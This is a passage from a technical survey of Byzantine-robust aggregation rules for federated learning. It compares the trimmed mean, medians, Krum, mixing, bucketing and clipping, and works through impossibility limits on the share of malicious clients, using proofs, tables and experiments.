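It is enough to consider one coordinate, because Allouah and colleagues show that a bound for single coordinates carries over to whole vectors. Raising an input never lowers the trimmed mean. The attacker therefore pushes it up the furthest by sending huge values from all f clients. The server discards these values and the f lowest honest ones, and averages the n − 2f highest honest values. Let a be the mean of those it keeps and b the mean of the honest values it discards. Then:

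- error: f(a − b)/(n − f)
- honest variance: at least f(n − 2f)(a − b)²/(n − f)²

The variance equals this amount if the values within each of the two groups are equal, and any spread within a group adds to it. So the squared error divided by the variance is at most f/(n − 2f). The same bound holds for pushing the result down instead of up.

κ also has an exact value for the coordinate-wise median. With 100 clients and f huge values, the median is the midpoint of the two lowest of the 51 − f highest honest values, so it cannot exceed the mean of those 51 − f values. The other 49 honest values replace the discarded ones in the calculation, which gives κ ≤ 49/(51 − f). The input with 49 ones and 51 zeros reaches this bound. For f = 20, κ is 0.33 for the trimmed mean and 1.58 for the median, far below the upper bounds of 2.67 and 7.11. At f = 49 the two rules are identical, because trimming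 leaves only the two middle values.

Recent papers still use the same lower limit, including *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) and *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025).

Other rules have guarantees of the same order. In the clustering rule of Yi and colleagues, the server finds the n − f nearest updates to each update and returns the mean of the tightest group. Its κ has the same upper bound that Allouah and colleagues proved for the trimmed mean. Yi and colleagues point out that the trimmed mean wastes honest information by discarding 2f values in every coordinate, while their rule leaves out only f updates. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that ignores every update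 beyond a certain radius from the current estimate and repeats the calculation as the estimate moves. The ideal radius depends on the honest variance, which the server has to estimate.

### Mixing neighbours before aggregation

A server can also make the updates more alike before it applies a rule. Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbor mixing:

1. For each update, find the n − f updates closest to it, counting the update itself.
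2. Replace the update with their average.
3. Apply the chosen rule to the n averages.

This works because any two groups of n − f updates differ in at most f members. The group averaged around an honest update therefore shares most of its members with the honest group. Malicious updates enter that group only if they are close to the honest update, so they cannot shift the average far. If the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f) and still requires n > 2f.

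Mixing lowers the upper bound substantially when f is small. With 5 malicious clients out of 100, the bound for Krum falls from 6.15 to 3.01, but with 20 it rises from 7.77 to 17.5. Wang and colleagues note that the bound improves only if f/n < κ/(8 + 9κ). The right-hand side is always below 1/9, so mixing cannot improve the bound for any rule when more than 11 out of 100 clients are malicious.

In experiments it helps well beyond that. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, and gave the honest clients very different mixes of digits. They tried five attacks and compared mixing with bucketing, an older method that averages random groups of updates. The table gives the accuracy under the most damaging attack:

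| Rule | Alone | After bucketing | After mixing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 40% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

Without an attack, plain averaging reached 98%. The trimmed mean did badly on its own even though its κ is the smallest possible. κ describes the worst input in a single round, relative to a variance that was very large here, whereas the experiments measured whole training runs under particular attacks. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case analysis would explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean so much.

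### Bucketing can halve the limit

Karimireddy and colleagues introduced bucketing to help rules such as Krum when clients' data differ:

1. Shuffle the n updates at random.
2. Divide them into buckets of s.
3. Average each bucket.
4. Apply the chosen rule to the averages.

Averaging s honest updates divides their variance by s. But one malicious client can control its bucket's average, so the share of malicious averages can be s times the share of malicious clients. With 100 clients and buckets of two, 25 malicious clients can land in 25 different buckets. They then control half of the 50 averages, and the median no longer protects the server. The guaranteed limit falls from 49 malicious clients to 24, or from one half to one quarter, as Wang and colleagues point out.

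A random shuffle usually does better than this. On average, 25 malicious clients contaminate 22 of the 50 buckets, because some of them share a bucket. All 25 land in different buckets in about one shuffle out of 57, but training takes hundreds or thousands of rounds, so with a new shuffle each round this will almost certainly happen at least once. With 30 malicious clients, the average number of contaminated buckets is more than 25.

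Karimireddy and colleagues set the bucket size s to δmax/δ, rounded down, where δmax is the share of malicious clients the rule tolerates and δ is the share the server expects. For 10 malicious clients out of 100 and a rule that tolerates just under one half, s is 4, and at most 10 of the 25 bucket averages contain a malicious update. With 20 malicious clients, s is 2. With more than 25, s is 1, which leaves the updates unchanged.

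### High limit or small error?

The next table compares the rules for 100 clients. A range gives the best proven lower and upper bounds on κ. The limits hold if the server sets f correctly.

| Rule | Condition | Largest f | κ for f = 20 | κ for f = 40 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average | f = 0 | 0 | no bound | no bound |
| Trimmed mean | n > 2f | 49 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | n > 2f | 49 | 1.58 | 4.45 |
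| Geometric median | n > 2f | 49 | 1.58–7.11 | 4.45–36 |
| Krum, original version | n > 2f + 2 | 48 | at least 1.58 | at least 4.45 |
| Krum, one more neighbour | n > 2f | 49 | 1.58–7.77 | 4.45–17.5 |
| MultiKrum, m = n − f | n > 2f | 49 | 1.33–4.43 | 2–17.3 |
| Clustering rule of Yi and colleagues | n > 2f | 49 | 0.33–2.67 | 2–36 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean | n > 2f | 49 | 0.33–2.67 | 2–16 |
| Median after buckets of two | n > 4f | 24 | at least 0.33 | over the limit |
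| Bulyan | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 | at least 0.33 | over the limit |

On these figures, the trimmed mean has both the highest limit and the smallest worst-case error. It also needs little computation, because the server only sorts the values in each coordinate, while Krum, mixing and the clustering rule compare every pair of updates. If honest clients' data differ a lot, the MNIST results support mixing first, even for values of f at which the proven bound gets worse.

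The server faces the same trade-off when it sets f. A trimmed mean that allows for 49 malicious clients keeps only two values per coordinate. A high setting reduces accuracy even if the attackers never appear. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* gives a bound under which a server that allows for 40 malicious clients when there are only 10 cannot guarantee a κ below 40/50 = 0.8. A correct setting would allow a κ of 0.125. Bulyan or bucketing makes sense only if the server can be confident that fewer than a quarter of clients are malicious.

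Staying under a rule's limit doesn't ensure a usable model. Yi and colleagues trained a handwritten-character classifier with 14 of 35 clients malicious (40%), which is within the limits of Krum, the trimmed mean and both medians. All clients drew from the same data. Under the most damaging of six attacks, accuracy was 2% with the trimmed mean or the coordinate-wise median, 1% with Krum and 0% with the geometric median. Each client used only three images per step, so honest gradients were very noisy, and κ multiplies that noise.

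Accuracy stayed at 61% or more when the server computed two candidate models per round, one suited to sneak attacks and one to siege attacks, and let the clients vote on them using fresh data. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), clients report their losses on a trial model, and the server uses these to adjust each client's weight during training. The server also caps the individual weights and the number of clients whose updates count. Both methods need a second exchange of messages in every round.

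## Lower the limit when clients' data differ

A robust rule's guaranteed accuracy depends on the variance among the honest clients' gradients. When clients' data differ, that variance can grow as fast as the gradient the server is trying to estimate. Training can then fail well before half of the clients are malicious, and in one simple case it fails when just over one third are.

### Why differing data protect an attacker

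When all clients draw from the same distribution, honest updates differ only through sampling noise, which larger batches reduce. But if one hospital treats mostly children and another mostly elderly people, their gradients differ however many records they use. A malicious client can then send the update that a hospital with unusual patients would, and the server can't reject it without also rejecting honest hospitals with such patients.

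Robust rules lose honest information this way even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST with 20 honest clients, no malicious ones, and some digits much rarer than others. When every client drew from the same mix of digits, every rule gave an accuracy of about 98% or higher. When the clients' digits differed, plain averaging reached 99%, but Krum fell to 90%, the geometric median to 83% and the coordinate-wise median to 80%. Models trained with these three rules learned only the most common digits.

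### Measuring the differences

Older analyses assume that the honest variance stays below a constant G² for every possible model. Under that assumption the limit remains one half, and differences between clients only increase the final error.

Allouah and colleagues, in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that the assumption fails even for least-squares regression. In their example, two honest clients predict a target by multiplying an input by a single parameter x. One client has input 1 and target 0, so its loss is ½x² and its gradient is x. The other has input 0 and target 1, so its prediction is 0 for every x and its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is x/2 and the honest variance is x²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once x is large enough.

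They therefore use a weaker condition, (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets honest clients disagree more when their average gradient is large:

honest variance ≤ G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)²

At the honest optimum, the average gradient is zero, so G alone limits the disagreement there. B limits how fast the disagreement grows elsewhere. In the two-client example, the disagreement and the squared average gradient are both x²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

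The same two kinds of client show how B lowers the limit in a system of 100. A curved client has the loss ½x², and a flat client has a constant loss. Only the curved clients' losses depend on x, so the honest optimum is x = 0. The variance of the honest clients' gradients divided by the square of their average gradient equals the number of flat honest clients divided by the number of curved ones, so B = 1 allows at most as many flat honest clients as curved ones.

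Suppose 34 clients are malicious, 34 are curved and 32 are flat. The malicious clients send 0, just as flat clients do, so the server receives 34 copies of x and 66 zeros. The trimmed mean discards the 34 highest and the 34 lowest values, which leaves only zeros. The model therefore stays at its starting point, however far that is from the optimum.

With 33 malicious clients, at least 34 of the 67 honest ones must be curved. The trimmed mean now discards 33 values at each end, and the 34 that remain include one copy of x. The aggregate is x/34, which is small but has the right sign, so training eventually reaches the optimum.

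### The limit for every method

A cleverer method than the trimmed mean cannot raise this limit. Allouah and colleagues proved that, if a system is known only to satisfy the condition for some B and some positive G, no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Below that limit, no algorithm can guarantee that the honest loss ends closer to its minimum than

fG² / (8μ(n − (2 + B²)f)).

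| B² | Limit on f/n | Largest f with 100 clients | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) for f = 9 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 24 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 9 | 0.90 |

Multiplying the last column by G²/(8μ) gives the smallest error an algorithm could guarantee against nine malicious clients. The limit is one-third when B = 1, which means the honest gradients' standard deviation can be as large as their average plus an allowance for G.

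The proof builds a system in which the server can't tell who is honest. It has three groups of clients, with these losses for a model x:

- f clients in the z group have the loss ½α‖x − z‖², so they prefer the model z.
- n − 2f clients in the flat group have the loss ‖x‖²/(2K). They prefer the model 0, but only slightly if K is large.
- f clients in the zero group have the loss ½α‖x‖² and strongly prefer 0.

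Either the zero group or the z group is malicious. If the zero group is malicious, the honest optimum is close to z when K is large, because the flat clients have little effect on it. If the z group is malicious, the honest optimum is exactly 0. The server receives the same losses in both cases, so any model it returns is far from at least one of the two optima.

The honest clients must satisfy the condition in both cases, which restricts how far z can be from 0. Near z, the flat clients' gradients have length about ‖z‖/K, which G limits. In the proof, ‖z‖² grows in proportion to K, so ‖z‖/K shrinks as z moves away from 0, and G doesn't prevent z from being very far away.

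Far from both optima, the flat clients' gradients are negligible next to those of the other honest clients. As in the example with curved and flat clients, the honest variance is then about (n − 2f)/f times the squared average gradient. B² must therefore be at least (n − 2f)/f, which is the same as f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²). Once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), K can be as large as desired, and so can the distance between the two optima.

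Below the limit, K is bounded. With 100 clients, f = 33 and B = 1, the proof uses K = 34/μ, and the two optima are about 5.7G/μ apart. The server's best choice is the midpoint, where the honest loss exceeds its minimum by 33G²/(8μ) in either case, which equals the lower bound. With f = 20, the two optima are only 0.7G/μ apart.

The theorem limits what can be guaranteed for all losses that satisfy the condition, so a particular system might tolerate more malicious clients. Losses that satisfy the condition for one B also satisfy it for every larger B. A designer should therefore look for the smallest B for which the condition holds, even if that requires a larger G.

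### Gradient descent can reach the limit

The matching guarantee comes from analyzing one step of gradient descent with step size 1/L. Let g be the average honest gradient and e the error of the aggregate.

1. Smoothness of the loss ensures that one step lowers the honest loss by at least (‖g‖² − ‖e‖²)/(2L).
2. The robustness condition and (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity together give ‖e‖² ≤ κG² + κB²‖g‖².
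3. The honest loss therefore falls by at least ((1 − κB²)‖g‖² − κG²)/(2L).

If κB² is less than 1, the loss keeps falling while ‖g‖² is above κG²/(1 − κB²). If κB² is 1 or more, the error can be as large as the gradient and cancel it at any distance from the optimum.

The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f). For a rule that achieves it, the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), the same limit as in the impossibility theorem. The leftover squared gradient is at most fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f), which is four times the corresponding lower bound.

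In 2023, Allouah and colleagues did not know of a rule that attains this κ. They matched the lower bound on the error up to a constant factor with nearest neighbor mixing, but their guarantee held only up to a smaller share of malicious clients. The trimmed mean does attain this κ.

With other rules, the guarantee covers far fewer clients. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, analyse a Huber-type rule, which shortens distant updates instead of discarding them, and prove that its κ is at most 2f/(n − 3f). The next table shows how many malicious clients the condition κB² < 1 allows when n = 100 and B = 1:

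| Rule and value of κ | Largest f |
|---|---:|
| Trimmed mean, exact κ | 33 |
| Huber-type rule, upper bound of Gaucher and colleagues | 19 |
| Trimmed mean, upper bound from 2023 | 11 |
| Mixing, then trimmed mean, upper bound | 9 |
| Coordinate-wise median, exact κ | 1 |

Better proofs might raise the middle three entries, but not the last, which is the median's limit of 1. Suppose 49 clients are curved, 49 are flat and send 0, and two malicious clients also send 0. The server receives 51 zeros, so the median is 0 and the model never moves. The median's limit was 49 when the aggregate only had to stay bounded.

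Training also slows down as f approaches the limit. For strongly convex losses, the number of rounds in the guarantee grows by a factor of 1/(1 − κB²). With the trimmed mean and B = 1, that factor is 1.5 for 20 malicious clients, 4 for 30 and 34 for 33. Over the same range, the bound on the leftover squared gradient rises from 0.5G² to 3G² and then 33G². Allouah and colleagues saw such a slowdown in experiments, but it is not known whether every robust method must slow down.

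### Experiments on digits and least squares

Allouah and colleagues tested the limit with logistic regression on MNIST. Each of ten honest clients held images of a single digit, the most extreme difference possible for this task. They added one to nine malicious clients that reversed the signs of their gradients. The server applied nearest neighbor mixing, followed by Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

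All four combinations failed consistently once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. Three malicious clients made up 23% of the total, and four made up 29%. The older theory did not explain why the combinations failed so early.

The result supports the claim that differing data lower the limit, but it doesn't measure B. Setting 1/(2 + B²) to one quarter would give B² = 2, but only by assuming the best possible rules and the worst possible attack and data. A better rule might have tolerated more than a quarter of clients being malicious, and a stronger attack might have needed fewer of them.

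In a later experiment, reported in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) again used MNIST, ten honest clients and extreme differences in data, but tried five attacks. With mixing followed by the trimmed mean or the geometric median, one malicious client out of 11 cut accuracy to about 15%. The same calculation would give a B² of 9 for this result.

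Least-squares regression allows a closer comparison with theory, because L and μ can be computed exactly. In a first test, Allouah and colleagues gave each of seven honest clients one data point and added three malicious clients. Training converged under four attacks, although the older theory gave no guarantee for this task.

They then used 20 honest clients and between one and 19 malicious ones, and compared the final loss with their upper bound. The two curves had similar shapes, and the bound predicted the results best when few clients were malicious. When more than a quarter were malicious, the bound was useless because the predicted error was larger than the loss before training. They attribute this to loose constants in the proof. The comparison is also less strict than it looks, because they set κ to the largest value observed during training, and an attack they did not try could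 have produced a larger one.

### How large is B in a real system?

For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues give a formula:

B² = 2L/μ − 1

Here L is the largest smoothness constant of any honest client's loss, and μ is the strong-convexity constant of the average honest loss. The corresponding G² is twice the average squared length of the honest gradients at the optimum. The proof writes each honest client's gradient as its value at the optimum plus the change since then. The squared length of this sum is at most twice the sum of the two squared lengths, which gives the factor of 2. The average squared change is at most L/μ times the squared length of the average gradient, and subtracting that squared length gives the −1.

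Gaucher and colleagues state a slightly better bound, B² ≤ 2(L/μ − 1), which follows from the same proof if one subtracts the average before splitting the square. The improvement matters most when L = μ, where it lowers the bound on B² from 1 to 0 and raises the limit from one third to one half. In that case every honest loss has the same curvature, so the differences between gradients never grow, B is 0, and the one-third limit comes only from a loose step in the proof of the older bound.

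Both formulas can overestimate B. In the two-client example, L is 1 and μ is ½:

| Source of B² | B² | Largest f with 100 clients |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct calculation | 1 | 33 |
| 2(L/μ − 1) | 2 | 24 |
| 2L/μ − 1 | 3 | 19 |

For realistic models the gap can be very large. In the MNIST experiment, the penalty on large parameters guarantees only that μ is at least 0.0001. If L were 1 and μ no larger than that, the newer formula's limit would be below one malicious client in 20,000, but training still worked with three malicious clients out of 13. Neural networks usually have no positive μ, so the formulas don't apply to them.

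The alternative is to estimate B from gradients. Allouah and colleagues did this for the MNIST task:

1. Train without malicious clients to find the honest optimum.
2. Pick a distant model and place 101 evenly spaced models on the line from there to the optimum.
3. Measure the honest variance and the average honest gradient at each one.
4. Try 100 values of B² between 0 and (n − 2f)/f, and find the smallest G² that satisfies the condition at all 101 models.
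5. Keep the pair that gives the smallest error bound.

The resulting bound was far below the one based on G alone. But the method can't show that a system has exceeded the limit, because the largest B² it tries, (n − 2f)/f, is the value at which the limit equals f/n. It also checks only one line through a space with hundreds of dimensions. The condition must hold everywhere in that space, so the true differences may be larger.

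In a running system, the server also can't identify which gradients come from honest clients, so malicious clients can distort its estimate of B. A designer could measure B on a trusted sample of clients before deployment, but the result would apply only if the other clients' data differed in the same way.

### Making B smaller

B can shrink as clients use more data, at least for some tasks. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) studies regression in which each client's data follow a different true model but all clients' inputs have the same distribution. For linear regression, the clients' expected losses then have the same curvature everywhere, so the differences between the true models only add a constant to the honest variance, and this constant is part of G. Honest clients disagree more farther from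 the optimum only because of random differences between their batches. These differences add a term to B² proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the number of fresh samples each client uses per round.

With enough samples, any finite κ satisfies κB² < 1, and the limit returns to one half. This requires a larger batch. Under the condition Toso and colleagues prove, going from 33 to 49 malicious clients out of 100 with the trimmed mean takes about 25 times as many samples per client. The error caused by differences between the true models remains, and it grows with κ. Toso and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear regression under further assumptions.

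The assumption about inputs is essential, because if curved clients have only the input 1 and flat clients have only the input 0, B stays at 1 even when each client collects a million records. Toso and colleagues also assume new data in every round, whereas most federated clients reuse a fixed dataset.

For classification, *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proposes reweighting the classes in each client's loss towards a common mix. With this reweighting, honest clients' gradients converge to the same vector as local datasets grow, so the variance among them approaches zero. The method can't help a client that holds only one class, since it has no other classes to reweight. Malicious clients can also distort the common mix, and they distort it most by putting all their weight on the class that honest clients weight least.

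Accelerated gradient methods need fewer rounds than ordinary gradient descent, but their guarantees require a smaller κB², which can lower the limit on malicious clients. Gaucher and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case and ignoring constant factors, ordinary gradient descent tolerates a malicious share of μ/L. Their accelerated method tolerates (μ/L)^1.5, while earlier accelerated methods that allow this kind of error tolerated (μ/L)² or less. With L/μ = 10, their method tolerates about a third of the malicious share that ordinary gradient descent does.

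### Adaptive clipping

The impossibility proof moves z arbitrarily far away, which makes some honest gradients arbitrarily large at the start of training. Real systems usually start from a model with moderate gradients. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) therefore bounds the differences between honest gradients only at the initial model. A finite bound always exists there, but a large one weakens the guarantee.

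Adaptive robust clipping, which Allouah and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper, also benefits from a good starting point. Before applying a robust rule, the server limits the length of the updates:

1. Sort the updates by length.
2. Compute k = 2f(n − f)/n, rounded down.
3. Shorten the k longest updates to the length of the next longest, without changing their direction.

With n = 100 and f = 20, the server clips the 32 longest updates to the length of the 33rd. At least 13 of those 33 updates are honest, so after clipping, no update is longer than the longest honest one. This limits how far attackers can move the model in each round.

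The clipping threshold has to adapt to the updates. If all honest clients sent the same vector of length 2 and the server clipped everything to length 1, the aggregate would be half as long as it should be. Adaptive clipping avoids this error and raises κ by at most 2f/(n − 2f).

In experiments, clipping helped most when clients' data differed strongly. All the rules tested also used nearest neighbor mixing, and the figures are for the most damaging of five attacks. On MNIST with ten honest clients and extreme differences, clipping raised accuracy from about 15% to more than 85% when there were one or two malicious clients. With three, the trimmed mean still reached about 70%. With milder differences and seven malicious clients out of 17, clipping raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%.

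In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one of the 17 clients was malicious. When the clients' data differed strongly, adaptive clipping raised accuracy from 16% to 60% for the geometric median and from 41% to 61% for the trimmed mean. Training without malicious clients reached 70%.

The benefit of clipping depends on the starting point, as the theory suggests. When the researchers multiplied the initial MNIST parameters by five, accuracy fell to about 10% with or without clipping. Training without attackers also did badly from that starting point.

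Allouah and colleagues prove that clipping keeps the error finite for any malicious share below one half if the initial honest gradients are bounded. This is consistent with the limit of 1/(2 + B²) because that limit allows arbitrarily large initial gradients. But above the limit, the proven bound on the final squared gradient is more than 320 times the square of the longest initial honest gradient, so returning the initial model without any training would give a better guarantee.

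The curved and flat clients provide a counterexample to their conclusion that adding adaptive clipping has no downside. Suppose 37 clients are curved, 37 are flat and 26 malicious clients send 0, so that B = 1. The trimmed mean alone returns 11x/48, and training reaches the optimum. With adaptive clipping, k is 38, but only 37 updates differ from zero, so the server shortens all updates to length zero and the model never moves. In this example, clipping lowers the trimmed mean's limit from 33 malicious clients to at most 25, although it protects real models well against the attacks tested so far.

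## Check whether a one-third condition comes from the proof

Allouah and colleagues proved that when the fraction of malicious clients exceeds 1/(2 + B²), every algorithm fails on some losses that meet their condition. Many other published conditions are only shown to be sufficient. A theorem that guarantees convergence for f < n/3 doesn't establish what happens above one third. The rule might fail there, another rule might work, or a better proof might cover the same rule.

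### Dropping the longest gradients

Liu and colleagues used comparative gradient elimination (CGE) in their six-client experiment. The server sorts the gradients by length, drops the f longest and adds up the other n − f. They prove that this works if

f/n < 1/(1 + 2L/μ).

The argument is simplest under exact redundancy, where all honest clients' gradients are zero at the same optimum. Let D be the distance from the current model to that optimum.

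1. Together, the n − f honest gradients pull the model towards the optimum with a strength of at least (n − f)μD. This follows from strong convexity.
2. No honest gradient is longer than LD, because it is zero at the optimum and smoothness limits how fast it can change.
3. Up to f false gradients may survive the sorting, and the server then drops equally many honest ones. This costs at most fLD of the pull.
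4. A surviving false gradient is no longer than the honest gradients that the server dropped. The false gradients therefore push the model away with a strength of at most fLD.

The remaining pull is at least (n − f)μD − 2fLD. It is positive if (n − f)μ > 2fL, which rearranges to the condition above. Since L is never smaller than μ, the limit is at most one third. With 100 clients, the condition allows at most 33 malicious clients when L/μ = 1, 19 when L/μ = 2 and 4 when L/μ = 10.

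The condition stays the same under approximate redundancy, but the error bound grows steeply near the limit. For L = μ and 100 clients, the bound is 200ε with 20 malicious clients and 13,200ε with 33. The exhaustive search over groups of clients guarantees an error of at most 2ε in both cases.

The guarantee doesn't cover the six-client experiment. With L/μ at about 2.8, the condition allows a malicious share of about 15%, but one client in six is 17%. Training still ended close to the honest optimum under both attacks.

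### A real limit, but only for this rule

A stronger attack shows that no better proof could raise CGE's limit. Suppose L = μ and 66 honest clients all have the loss ½x², so each sends x. The other 34 clients are malicious and send −0.99x. The server drops the 34 longest gradients, which are all honest. The remaining 32 copies of x and 34 copies of −0.99x sum to −1.66x, so the model moves away from the optimum. With 33 malicious clients, the sum is 1.33x and the model moves towards the optimum. The same attack works for larger values of L/μ if f of the honest clients have the steepest loss allowed.

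Other rules handle this example correctly. The honest variance is zero, so any rule with a finite κ must return exactly x. The trimmed mean does so with up to 49 malicious clients.

The trimmed mean also has the better guarantee for larger values of L/μ. If honest losses are convex and share an optimum, the squared length of each honest gradient is at most L times D times that gradient's pull towards the optimum. Let g be the average honest gradient. The average squared length over the honest clients is then at most LD‖g‖. Since D is at most ‖g‖/μ, this is at most (L/μ)‖g‖². Subtracting ‖g‖² leaves an honest variance of at most (L/μ − 1)‖g‖². This is gradient dissimilarity with G = 0 and B² = L/μ − 1, so the condition κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(1 + L/μ).

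The table gives the largest guaranteed f for 100 clients under exact redundancy and convex losses:

| Method | Condition on f/n | L/μ = 1 | L/μ = 2 | L/μ = 10 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CGE | below 1/(1 + 2L/μ) | 33 | 19 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | below 1/(1 + L/μ) | 49 | 33 | 9 |
| Exhaustive search | below 1/2 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

The exhaustive search in the last row is far too slow to use, but it reaches the exact optimum under CGE's assumptions with any honest majority. Therefore, no limit below one half can apply to all methods under those assumptions.

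The curved and flat clients from the previous section are no exception, because they lack redundancy. With 34 malicious clients, redundancy requires that any 32 honest clients be enough to determine the optimum, and the 32 flat clients are not enough.

### Why the formula for B gives the same threshold

Putting the upper estimate B² = 2L/μ − 1 into the limit 1/(2 + B²) gives 1/(1 + 2L/μ), which is CGE's condition. Since the limit applies to every method, CGE might seem optimal. Allouah and colleagues even write that their theorem justifies earlier conditions that depend on the condition number.

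The impossibility theorem helps explain why such conditions get stricter as L/μ grows, but it doesn't make CGE's condition necessary. All losses with a given L/μ satisfy gradient dissimilarity with B² = 2L/μ − 1, but so do many other losses, and the proof can use those instead. For instance, when L = μ, the formula gives B = 1, although the true B is 0. The theorem also requires a positive G, and under exact redundancy G can be zero.

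Even the factor of 2 has a different origin in each case. In CGE's condition, it comes from counting both the honest gradients lost and the false ones admitted. In the formula for B², it comes from splitting the square of a sum, which is unnecessary when honest gradients are zero at the optimum.

### One rule with two thresholds

Gupta and colleagues proved their one-quarter limit for a rule in which the server discards the f models farthest from the current one. In the simplest case, where each client takes a single step, this is the same rule as dropping the f longest gradients, because each client's model moves by the step size times the length of its gradient.

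The assumptions about the losses are also the same, but their condition amounts to f/n ≤ 1/(1 + 3L/μ). With 100 clients and L = μ, it allows 25 malicious clients instead of 33. The stricter condition ensures that at least a third of the honest pull remains, which they use to prove that the distance to the optimum shrinks by a fixed factor in every round. The difference of eight clients comes from the proof, because a smaller step size would achieve the same result anywhere below CGE's limit. The pull shrinks in proportion to the step size, while the risk of overshooting shrinks with the square of the step size.

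Allouah and colleagues make a similar choice within one paper. Their main theorem, combined with their estimate of B², requires κ(2L/μ − 1) < 1. A corollary for convex losses instead assumes κ(3L/μ − 1) ≤ 1, which keeps the constant in the error bound at 3. For a rule with the smallest possible κ, this stricter assumption lowers the best-case limit on the fraction of malicious clients from one third to one quarter.

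A version without a server has a still lower threshold. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2020), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy*, let each client discard the f models farthest from its own. They prove exact recovery if

f/(n − f) < (√(1 + μ/L) − 1)².

For L = μ, this allows 14 malicious clients out of 100. The lack of a server makes the problem harder, but it does not explain the whole drop, because clients in the same fully connected network could simulate a server that runs CGE and tolerate 33.

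Sometimes a proof restricts the data more than the number of attackers. Liu and colleagues' analysis of the trimmed mean requires any two honest gradients to differ by less than μ/(L√d) times the length of the longer one, where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters and L = μ, the limit is 0.1% of that length. The √d appears because they bound the error in each coordinate by the difference between whole gradients. The κ argument needs no such condition because it compares each coordinate's error with the variance in that coordinate.

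### MultiKrum and n > 3f

A condition of n > 3f can also belong to a theorem about a rule's weakness. Bareilles and colleagues prove that MultiKrum's κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f) if n > 3f. The same paper proves that MultiKrum is robust whenever n > 2f, so it does not need n > 3f to be robust.

This construction generalizes the earlier MultiKrum example: f honest clients send −1, n − 2f honest clients send 0, and f malicious clients send a number just below 1. Leaving out a common factor, each 0 scores just under f, each −1 scores n − 2f, and each malicious update scores slightly less than n − 2f. If n > 3f, the zeros have the best scores and the malicious updates come next, so the server averages these two groups. The squared error of that average is then 4f/(n − 2f) times the honest variance.

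When more than a third of clients are malicious, the zeros have the worst scores instead, and the calculation no longer applies. Bareilles and colleagues attribute the condition to their proof technique and add that for n ≤ 3f the construction gives no better bound than f/(n − 2f), the lower bound for all rules.

With 40 malicious clients out of 100, the server averages 40 malicious values near 1 with 20 of the honest −1s and gets about 1/3. The honest mean is −2/3, so MultiKrum's κ is at least 4.5, compared with 2 for the general bound. A different mix of honest values shows that κ is even larger. If 30 honest clients send −1 and 30 send 0, the server averages the 40 malicious values with 20 zeros and gets about 2/3. The honest mean is −1/2, so κ is at least 5.44. For f = 40, MultiKrum's κ is therefore between 5.44 and 17.3.

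The lower bound from the modified construction just above one third is close to the bound from the original construction just below it. The bound is 3.88 for 33 malicious clients and 4.12 for 34, with 33 honest clients at each value. MultiKrum does not change at n = 3f in a way that would explain the condition.

### The halfspace median

In robust statistics, one third is the exact limit of the halfspace median, also called the Tukey median. It extends the ordinary median to several dimensions by choosing the deepest point. In the plane, a point's depth is the smallest number of updates on either side of any line through it, including updates on the line. In higher dimensions, hyperplanes replace the lines.

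Suppose the honest updates are symmetric around a centre, meaning that every line through it has at least half of them on each side. The centre's depth is then at least (n − f)/2, whatever the malicious clients send. A point far away from all honest updates has a depth of at most f, because some line through it has only malicious updates on one side. The distant point can be the deepest only if f ≥ (n − f)/2, which simplifies to f ≥ n/3. With 100 clients, the limit is 33 malicious clients.

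Malicious clients can reach this limit by all sending the same distant vector, which then has depth f. In one dimension, the median tolerates this attack until f reaches n/2, because moving towards the malicious values puts more honest values behind it. Moving towards them does not help in the plane. Draw a line through the distant vector and any point near the honest updates. One side of the line contains at most about half of the honest updates, and tilting the line slightly around that point puts the malicious vectors on the other side. No point near the honest updates can therefore have a depth much above (n − f)/2.

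Later work has proved the same one-third limit under broader conditions. Donoho and Gasko, among others, had assumed continuous distributions and a stronger form of symmetry. Liu, Luo and Zuo (2016), in *The limit of finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median*, needed only the symmetry described above and a distribution that puts no probability on any hyperplane through the centre. *Tukey's Depth for Object Data* (2021) extends the guarantee of at least one third to general metric spaces, where only distances are defined. The exact values can differ for small samples. *Finite sample breakdown point of Tukey's halfspace median* (2016) gives an example in the plane with three honest points and one false one, where the deepest point stays inside the triangle formed by the honest points.

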